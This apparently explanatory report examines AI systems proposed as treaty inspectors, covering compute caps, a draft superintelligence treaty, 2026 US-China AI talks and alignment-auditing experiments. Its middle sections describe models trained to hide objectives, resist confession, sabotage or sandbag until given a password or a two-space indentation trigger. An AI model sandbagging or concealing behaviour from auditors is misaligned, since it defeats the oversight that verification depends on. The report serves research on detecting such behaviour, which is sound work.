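# AI inspectors that approach the capability limits they enforce

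## What is an AI inspector, and what limits would it enforce?

An AI inspector is an AI system that the parties to an agreement accept as a way to check compliance with it. The idea comes from a debate over whether states or AI companies could agree to hold back the most powerful systems and still assure one another that nobody was cheating. No agreement in force has such an inspector, so any description of its role must draw on draft treaties, policy papers and the little diplomacy related to them.

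In a hypothetical case, two rival states agree to cap the abilities of their AI systems. Each suspects that the other will secretly train something stronger, but neither wants the other's engineers to read its training code, because they might steal it. So they choose a model that both sides have examined, let it read each side's code and training logs inside a sealed room, and let only its verdict leave. Later, developers find new ways of training that the model does not recognise. The two states upgrade it, test it, and find that it is now just under the cap. Another upgrade would take it over the cap, but without one it may miss the violations it is there to catch.

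Whatever the details of the story, an inspector needs some understanding of AI research to recognise a disguised advance in it, and ability at AI research is one of the things such a cap would limit. How much of that ability an inspector needs is an open question.

### Two ways to write a limit

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides this into two tasks. Verifiers must confirm that a party's declared uses of computing power are what it claims and comply with the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The search for hidden data centres relies on satellites, sales records and intelligence services. An AI inspector would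 mostly check declared uses, to establish whether particular models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.

A limit here is any ceiling that an agreement sets on AI systems. It can be a compute cap, which restricts how many arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a developer may use to train a model. It can also be a capability threshold, which is a level of tested ability, for example in cyberattack or AI research, at which restrictions begin.

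The drafters fear capability, but they have a practical reason to write the rule in terms of compute, because an inspector can count compute before training starts. Suppose a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible round figure for mid-2020s hardware. A thousand such chips perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a party has set aside, and for how long, can tell on the first day whether the run will break a cap of 10^24 FLOP. An inspector enforcing a capability threshold gets no such warning, because someone has to train the model before anyone can test it. If the test finds the forbidden ability, the model already exists and somebody could copy it.

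A limit that is easy to check may not be the right one. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could confirm beyond doubt that its rival had stayed below some number of operations, or some score on a risk test, and still not know whether the limit addressed the danger that prompted it.

### A draft agreement and its thresholds

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most useful worked example of such rules, the full text of a draft treaty with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, until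 someone can build it safely. They expect this could take decades, and they concede that the political will for a halt does not exist.

Four lines summarize their rules on training. The right-hand column, which is not in the draft, is simple arithmetic using a round figure of 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Time for 1,000 chips to reach the lower bound |
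|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | – |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | About 7 hours |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | About 29 days |
| Post-training of an older model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | About 3 days |

Post-training is further training of a model after its first large training run. The draft would let people go on using current AI, and some models in use today already exceed 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Without the separate limit on post-training, a party could take one of these models and keep improving it despite the main cap.

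They set the ceiling low because, they write, nobody knows at what scale of training dangerous abilities appear. They think states could verify compliance because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier project (one that aims to build a model among the most capable in existence) needs thousands of them. The coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as manufacturers produce them, and monitor their use, beginning with whether a given set of chips is running an existing model or training a new one.

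A technical body, responsible under the agreement for verification and for adjusting its technical rules, would coordinate this work. It would report to an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. Other powerful states could join later. The draft also supports independent checking by each of the two countries, since neither is likely to trust the other's word or an international body's. An AI inspector would presumably have to satisfy both governments before it examined anything. The draft also contains an exemption clause, which permits for a stated purpose what the agreement otherwise forbids, and it is far from obvious how the thresholds apply to a model that does the inspecting.

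Checking the thresholds requires trustworthy meters and a good deal of intelligence work, but not a very clever inspector. Better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year, however, so a fixed compute cap permits increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore lets the parties change the thresholds, and it bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Staff interviews and whistleblower reports would help to enforce the ban. The case for an AI inspector is strongest here, because telling whether a change to a training program is routine maintenance or a forbidden gain in efficiency requires reading and understanding the program, not just counting chips.

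The two papers also differ in scale, which matters to anyone combining them. Baker and colleagues analyze only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. On the same round figure, 2,000 chips running for three months perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the level at which Scher and colleagues would impose a ban. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which ten chips would reach in a month. Much of what their draft would have inspectors watch is therefore smaller than the projects Baker and colleagues developed their methods for.

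### The jobs proposed for AI inspectors

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task in many steps without a person directing each one, could work inside a secured facility and design tests step by step for the model under examination. This job would need a skilled AI system. A good examiner looks at one answer before choosing the next question, whereas a developer who knows a fixed list of tests in advance can prepare a model for it. A human examiner who works this way learns a great deal about a rival's system and takes that knowledge home, but the operators would wipe the agent's memory afterwards. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues said it was unclear when AI agents would be ready for the task, though that judgement may be out of date.

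*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers in August 2026, gives AI a smaller role. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would each send human inspectors into the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres and could read, but not alter, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Much of this material already exists, because companies save the logs of their experiments and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes. The inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or outside AI systems that they trust, to search this material for possible violations, and a person would investigate whatever the AI system flagged.

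These inspectors would enforce much more than a compute cap. AI Frontiers lists restrictions on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, on how long agents may work unattended, and on how much computing power a company may use to run its models internally. Inspectors would also measure a model's abilities before and after post-training, and could block its deployment if they had risen too far. Training that made a model safer could continue as long as it did not also make the model much more capable. Most of these are effectively capability limits, and somebody has to judge the purpose of a piece of research to apply them.

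Confidentiality and scale are the two reasons for giving such work to an AI system, and the two proposals weigh them very differently.

For Baker and colleagues confidentiality comes close to being a condition of any agreement. By it they mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, theft above all. A person who has read a rival's training code cannot be made to forget it. The operators of an AI system can erase its memory and restrict what it sends out. If the only output is "compliant" or "not compliant", each inspection releases at most one bit of information, however much code the system has read. (The parties would still need to agree on the questions, since a state that could ask whatever it liked could extract a secret one bit at a time.)

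AI Frontiers largely sets that concern aside. It argues that AI companies already leak: employees change jobs and talk, foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, and hackers can get the rest, so inspection would reveal little that a determined state could not steal. The commentary gives reasons for this but no measurements, and even if it is right about theft, a government may find it harder to hand over secrets openly than to lose some of them. AI Frontiers wants to use AI systems for their reading speed, since a model can sort overnight through more of a company's messages, code and experiment logs than a visiting team could read. The commentary holds that human inspectors with such tools could begin without any new invention, but that depends on how well violations can be hidden from them.

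In either role, the inspector would be one of several verification tools. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. An AI inspector would mostly interpret what these layers collect, so faults in them would affect its conclusions. If a state can feed false records to the sensors, even a brilliant inspector will reach the wrong verdict. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the layers that rely on chips and devices until engineers make substantial progress on them. They also list the small, jointly secured computing clusters where confidential analysis would take place among the things still to be built.

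### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are a long way from any of this, though the United States and China have begun to talk. Their dialogue on AI dates from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported from a briefing at China's commerce ministry.

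Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to meet again by November and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official texts. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them an AI dialogue. The White House's term could mislead, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not refer to the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

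The agenda for the next round was modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed more basic tasks, namely agreeing on what counts as a major risk and settling which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the meeting date as 27 November, but it was published beforehand and does not report the outcome.

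The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding also sets no limit on compute or capability. On the same trip, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts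 to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Scher and colleagues propose that the two countries track chips together, but at present the US uses chips as leverage over China.

AI companies have gone somewhat further, at least in their statements. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand AI company employees urged the US government in July to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

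*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent work on verification between the two countries. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, three days before the date set for the talks. The paper starts with a step that diplomats have yet to take, turning a general aim into a concrete claim that someone can check. It then discusses three complementary approaches to checking that claim, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, more testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

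## How capable does an inspector have to be?

Much of verification requires no ability that an agreement would restrict. Inspectors have four main jobs: counting chips, matching records to declared work, reading training code for hidden research, and probing a finished model for skills that ordinary tests miss. The first two are mostly accounting and engineering. The argument for a highly capable AI inspector depends on the last two, and most experiments so far concern what a model conceals.

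### Four jobs and the skills they need

AI Frontiers proposes counting chips by requiring the leading chipmakers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the totals with the chips at declared sites, then check satellite images and electricity use for signs of undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Accountants, customs officers and image analysts can do all this with software far less capable than any limit a treaty would set. Somebody also has to make sure that the chips and meters report accurately, which takes hardware security skills that human engineers already have.

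Matching records to declared work is harder. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, physically secured chips check whether the declared work is reproducible, while power meters and similar sensors show roughly how much computing the site did in total. Any computing that the declared work doesn't account for is suspect. The comparison is largely arithmetic, but an owner can cheat by padding the declaration. Suppose efficient code would finish a job on 1,000 chips in 15 days, but the owner declares an inefficient version that takes 20. At 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, the five spare days provide about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows for post-training an older model.

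An inspector can notice the padding only if it knows how fast the job should run. Baker and colleagues list making that estimate as an open research problem, along with testing for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. People who can make such estimates are also good at making training more efficient, which is a kind of research the draft restricts.

To simplify the inspection of training code, Scher and colleagues propose that training between the two thresholds could use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. A novel method would itself be evidence of forbidden research. The inspector would then have to recognise the methods on the list, which is much easier than working out what an unfamiliar method does. But engineers constantly change their programs to fix bugs or move to new chips. An inspector with little understanding could flag every change it did not recognise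 and overwhelm the technical body with false alarms. It could also pass every change that looked routine and miss a new method split across a dozen harmless-looking edits. To do better, it has to predict how a change will affect training, which probably requires some ability at AI research.

Probing a model can take less skill than it seems. In a capture-the-flag test, a standard cybersecurity exercise, the model has to find a hidden string of text in a practice system. Human experts can design the exercise in advance, and a simple program can check the string. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it and not show it, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to sandbag, and some researchers fear that a capable model could start doing so without such training.

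### What AI auditors have found

The closest thing to a trial of AI inspectors is alignment auditing, the search of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. Researchers train a fault into a model, keep it secret from the auditor and count how often the auditor finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set this task for four teams of human researchers. Three teams discovered that the model had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training.

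Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, later gave the same game to an AI agent. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent solved it in 13% of attempts and often stuck to an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%. That figure may overstate the agent's ability, since they had used the same game to develop the agent.

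Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other searched for unspecified problems by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The gap between 88% and 42% matters for an agreement, even though the two tasks are not strictly comparable. A treaty that restricts cyberattack skills specifies what the inspector should look for, but a ban on research that advances AI does not, because the forbidden discovery is by definition something the inspector has not seen.

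Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in *AuditBench* (2026). They took Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They did this by training the copy on either sample conversations that displayed the behaviour or invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in all.

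The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most useful tool. With that tool, a second model wrote up to 100 varied opening passages, the target continued each as plain text, and the auditor read the results.

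Success rates varied widely around these averages. The auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with conversation alone. It found the scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of the model, though several tools raised that to 14 or 15. Models trained on sample conversations and given the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A government that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the training method that made it hardest to find, so the lowest figures are a better guide to treaty work than the average.

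Auditors may miss some planted behaviours in AuditBench because the models seldom show them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test a new detection method. It required each model to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than the unmodified model did. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all seven. The screened models were built on Qwen 3 14B, which is smaller than Llama, so the results from the Llama-based AuditBench models may not have the same problem.

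### False alarms and concealed ability

AuditBench provides little evidence about false accusations. Every target had a hidden behavior, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right, so a successful run could contain nine wrong guesses. That may be acceptable for a company looking for leads to investigate, but a technical body that has to accuse a government needs greater accuracy.

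When violations are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose an inspector reviews 1,000 pieces of work, of which ten break the rules. If it catches 58% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant work (an invented figure), about 50 of its roughly 55 alarms will be false.

Two experiments included innocent models, with opposite results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired a person with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two innocent ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

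*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) focused on models that conceal their abilities. A red team working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret trigger. One, code-named Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task until it received a password. The other, Oak, did badly only on capture-the-flag exercises, and performed at full strength when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The remaining three models did not hide their abilities, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion.

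A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers, with AI agents to help them read transcripts. They classified one model in five correctly. They suspected all three innocent models and cleared Cedar, declaring it "the only model that should be deployed". One innocent model was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The team expected more from a model of that size and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones. The AI agents made similar errors. One treated a score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous result.

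In a second round, with another 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models. Where time allowed, they fine-tuned a model on a single correct answer written by a stronger one. This raised Cedar's scores sharply, and the team correctly identified it as deliberately underperforming. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's cyber tasks, where Taylor and colleagues later measured a gain of about 35 percentage points. The team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because training also improved some models that weren't deliberately underperforming.

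That last problem matters less for an agreement than it did for the game. The blue team had to say whether a model was hiding its ability, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model can do. An inspector could therefore train every model briefly on correct answers and apply the threshold to the improved score, without deciding why the first score was low. This would require direct access to the model and someone who can produce correct answers. In a restricted field such as cyberattack, a human expert could write the answers, so the inspector would not need the restricted skill. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without having been trained to.

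### Does auditing skill rise with general ability?

If how well a model audits depends only on its general capability, any limit on capability also limits inspection. Ren, Basart and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ran many models through general tests, reduced each model's results to a single capability score, and measured how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. More capable models also scored as safer on many of the benchmarks, so a higher safety score might reflect only greater capability.

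Their work predates these auditing experiments, but researchers could run the same test on AuditBench by giving a dozen auditors of different strength the same 56 models and tools, then measuring how success varies with general ability. Sheshadri and colleagues used a single auditor, so their results cannot show this relationship.

Sheshadri and colleagues' account of the auditor's failures suggests that ability matters. The auditor never used a basic text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered one. It mistook one target's enthusiasm for flattery, although summaries of the target's conversations plainly described the enthusiasm growing with every turn. When a tool pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to a target's habit of faking solutions to coding problems, the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable model would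 probably make fewer such mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues think part of the gap may close as agents improve.

But much of the improvement in these experiments came without a stronger auditor. The best tool added 22.5 percentage points to Haiku's success rate, and running agents in parallel tripled the success rate in Anthropic's game. Anthropic also found that tools for searching the target's training data and reading its internal activity were essential to winning the game. On AuditBench, however, tools for reading internal activity were less effective than well-organised questioning, and they hurt performance on the hardest models. A treaty inspector could have access to training data that an outside auditor would never see, which might make up for much of the ability it lacks.

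For hidden research, however, the relevant skill is research itself, and AI systems are already good at some of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in a model, including deception, flattery and weakness to prompts that defeat its safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, aiming to improve several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. Their best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents off with ideas from human researchers did not help.

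In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic is reporting on its own product. The faults also came with public benchmarks, so the automated researchers always had a score to improve. A blog version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's narrower title fits the evidence better.

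This shows that current models can choose data and training methods without human guidance, which is work an inspector of code would have to understand. It doesn't show that the same agents could find a hidden advance in somebody else's code. Skill at choosing data and training methods could presumably raise scores on capability benchmarks as well as safety ones. An inspector with that skill would be hard to distinguish from the automated AI researchers that AI Frontiers proposes restricting.

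### How successive inspectors drift toward a limit

An inspector that is capable enough when the agreement is signed may not remain so. Developers find better algorithms and data, permitted models improve, and a secret project can use the same discoveries. The technical body will want better inspectors to keep up, and each new one will be closer to any fixed capability limit.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. Suppose the parties set a capability threshold at the level of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP on signing day. They train each new inspector with less computation than that, using the best methods of the time. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, an inspector trained with C FLOP reaches the threshold after log(10^24 / C) / log(r)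 years. For 3 × 10^23 FLOP and a threefold annual fall, that is log(3.33) / log(3), or about 1.1 years.

The table applies this formula to three sizes of inspector. The sixfold rate is an assumption, included to show what faster progress would do.

| Compute used to train the new inspector | Time to reach the threshold if needs fall 3 times a year | If they fall 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | About 13 months | About 8 months |
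| 10^23 FLOP | About 25 months | About 15 months |
| 10^22 FLOP | About 50 months | About 31 months |

A much smaller inspector would take longer to reach a capability limit, but the parties would have a weaker inspector in the meantime. Under a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, an inspector trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would never reach the limit, however capable it became, but neither would anyone else's model of that size. To keep the capability allowed under the cap steady, the parties would have to cut the cap threefold every year. After about four years, the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring.

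Progress is also uneven from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another discovery of that size, a new inspector trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP would match a model trained with about 2 × 10^24 FLOP using signing-day methods, and would pass the threshold in a single step.

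The research ban in the draft is meant to slow this down. If it worked perfectly, the approved methods would stay the same, and a new inspector trained with them would be no more capable than the old one. The ban would then protect the limit but somewhat weaken inspection, because a party that broke the ban would be using methods the inspector had never encountered, while the inspector could use only the old ones. How serious that is depends on how much secret research the ban fails to stop, which nobody can estimate in advance.

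An inspector can still become more capable after it is frozen. In the auditing experiments, better tools and parallel runs improved the auditor's performance without further training. Scher and colleagues also point to models that improve their answers by computing for longer when they run, and see this as an early sign that limits on training may come to matter less. If the parties test an inspector on signing day with simple tools and little running time, they may find two years later that the same model is over the threshold.

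All these dates are rough. The threefold rate describes general capability during a period of open research. If auditing skill rises more slowly than general capability, the parties will reach the limit before they have the inspector they need.

### Could a less capable inspector be enough?

There is a strong case that the parties do not need an AI system anywhere near the limit. A treaty would cap the abilities of machines but not human expertise, so people who already know how to train frontier models could inspect a laboratory without breaking any rule. Under the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes, they could question the staff, sort jobs by the computing power used and examine the largest first. A big training run needs thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from people in the building.

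Inspectors don't always have to understand a new method to notice it. If tests before and after post-training show that a model has improved much more than the declared computation and approved methods can explain, inspectors have grounds to stop its deployment and ask questions, even if none of them can find the code responsible.

People working on a secret project may also report it. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their proposal would ban, few enough for governments to interview many of them. If 50 people work on a secret project and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. This assumes that they decide independently, but colleagues under government pressure may not. Chip counts, interviews and whistleblowers would each catch some violations that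 the others missed, and a government that cheated would have to avoid detection by all three.

The weak point is research that AI agents do themselves. If only five people know the secret and each has the same 2% chance of reporting it, the probability of a report falls to about 10%. There is also more material to inspect. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describe three automated research projects in which each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. People who read the logs often got a wrong or biased impression of what happened, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), training also tends to leave AI agents with the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

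AI Frontiers partly concedes the point by giving its inspectors AI agents to search company data. Flagging material for a person takes less ability than reaching a verdict, but inspectors would rarely see what the agents didn't flag, so they could miss a well-disguised advance. Whole-lab inspection also does little by itself to reveal a concealed skill in a finished model, since the logs may contain no record of it. To find such a skill, inspectors would still need to test the model and have time to train it on correct answers.

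Another answer is to give the inspector judgement without the power to act. A narrow version might only compare training code with the approved list. It could stay far below any limit on general ability, but it would miss whatever the list did not cover. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version, a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories to explain the data it receives and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. As an inspector, it might estimate a 70% chance that a change to a program makes training more efficient, and leave people to decide what to do.

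Such a system could not copy itself out of a sealed room or sabotage the laboratory it was inspecting, as long as it really had no goals and no means to act. Someone would still have to decide what to ask. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking whether evidence fits a suspicion is easier than thinking of the right suspicion, which their auditor often failed to do. Human inspectors could supply the questions, but they would need enough expertise to know where an advance might be hidden.

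An inspector that can judge research well can also help do it. Suppose one in a thousand random changes to a training program makes it more efficient. A laboratory that has to try them all needs a thousand experiments to find it. If an inspector can reliably narrow the list to 20 candidates, the laboratory needs only 20. Even an inspector that never acts could therefore speed up the work it was meant to police if the wrong people could question it. Its operators would have to control who can question it, how often, and how much information it gives out.

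## Does the inspector count toward the limits?

It seems an agreement should restrict an inspector that could help a laboratory cheat. Whether the agreement's limits apply to the inspector depends on what they restrict: the computation used to train a model, the ability the model shows in tests, the chips its owner holds, or the way people use the model.

If the parties copy an old model into a sealed room and run it on 200 chips, a limit on training compute does not apply, because they are not training anything. A capability threshold applies if the model scores too high, whatever its age. A limit on chips counts the 200 like any others. It is less clear whether limits on use would apply. AI Frontiers' proposed restriction on unattended agents might rule out an inspector that spent a week reading a company's logs. One of Baker and colleagues' sample rules would halt large-scale deployment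 of a model with unmanageable risks, but 200 chips in a sealed room would be far below the scale they have in mind.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but their draft treaty mainly limits compute. Its rules are specific enough to apply to particular inspectors, and some of the results are odd.

### Four inspectors under the draft treaty

The table applies the draft's training rules to four invented examples of inspectors that the parties might want. The times again assume 4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second.

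| Inspector | New training | Result under the draft | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model from before the agreement, unchanged | None | Allowed | – |
| Old model with further training | 2 × 10^23 FLOP | Banned, at twice the post-training limit | About 6 days |
| Mid-sized new model | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Allowed if US and Chinese inspectors approve | About 14 days |
| Large new model | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Banned unless exempted | About 87 days |

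Article II of the draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Running a finished model doesn't change its parameters, so the unchanged old model needs no permission under Article IV, which limits training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have openly released many of these models. The parties could also give such a model better instructions, since the draft's definition of training methods doesn't include prompting. Only the chips it runs on would count toward the limits. If they exceed the 16-H100 limit, Article V requires them to be in a declared facility, and Article VII requires continuous monitoring of their use.

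A party could therefore use an old model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP as its inspector, but could not train a new one at that scale. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and both models start from the same methods, a new model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would need about 1.9 years of progress to match the old one. In the early years of an agreement, the strongest inspector available might be one that the training rules do not cover.

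Updating the old model is much harder because of the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training. The developers might try to split the work into smaller runs. Two runs of exactly 10^23 FLOP would each stay within the ban, though each would need approval. Twenty-one runs of slightly less than 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Article V forbids parties to split up their chips to escape monitoring, but Article IV has no matching rule for training and doesn't explicitly require successive runs to be added together. The Executive Council could still treat a planned series as one "computational process", and a sentence about cumulative totals would remove the ambiguity.

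Good intentions would not protect a party that exceeded the limit, because Article II requires the parties to assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. A state that gave its inspector too much post-training would be in the same legal position as one building superintelligence. Article XII lets other states disable the hardware as a last resort.

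The mid-sized new model can be trained legally, but the requirements are demanding. Before training starts, its developers must report the planned computation and hand over all the code and data for supervised review. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. A new technique for training better inspectors would first have to be added to the list of approved methods. The technical body can demand copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Those could include skill at AI research, which could also be the reason for building the inspector.

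A smaller problem is how the developers divide the 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Article II defines post-training as any training run that follows a model's first large one, which would include the later stages of a new model's training. If those stages used more than a fifth of the total, they would exceed the post-training limit even though the whole model was well below the main limit. Scher and colleagues' commentary indicates that they meant the lower limit for models that predate the agreement, so the broad definition is probably a drafting error.

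The approval procedure also conflicts with how Baker and colleagues would use an inspector. They suggest that a capable AI model could examine a party's data and code for signs of tampering, and they treat this model as one of the verifier's private tests, which must be protected from theft. A state that had read the model's training code and data would have a better chance of designing a violation it would miss. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, both governments would see that material for any new inspector above 10^22 FLOP.

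*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a version of the same text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It would instead have a party report the run to an international agency, which would keep the details to itself unless it found a violation. The party could go ahead if the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. That would protect an inspector's secrets better, but a rival government would have to trust the agency's silence as proof that the model was harmless.

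The large new model would use as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. Article IV bans the new model unless the technical body grants an exemption.

### Whether the technical body is bound

The cases so far involve an inspector developed by a state or a company. The technical body might also train one. It is an organ of the coalition that the parties form and is not itself a party to the draft. Article IV obliges "each Party" not to exceed the limits and not to let any entity within its jurisdiction do so.

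The technical body's computers would still have to be in some country. If the host state has jurisdiction over them, it must stop a banned run there, whoever started it. But international organisations commonly have immunity from their hosts' courts and police, and the draft contains no rule on whether this one would. With immunity, the technical body could argue that no prohibition in Article IV applied to it.

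Other provisions make this gap less dangerous. The approval rule in Article IV covers "training runs above the Monitored Threshold" without mentioning parties, so the technical body would apparently need both countries' written consent for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The United States and China also have their vetoes and together set the body's budget, so it could hardly train a frontier model if either objected. But if both agreed, it could train one without breaking a prohibition or using the exemption clause. The book-site version also addresses its prohibitions to parties, but most decisions of its supervising council need only a majority of the 15 members, so a large state could be outvoted.

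The gap also affects who would build the inspector. Since the United States and China are parties, any inspector they train for their own independent checks falls under every limit. A government that wanted a stronger inspector would have a reason to push for the technical body to build it.

### Re-running training to check it

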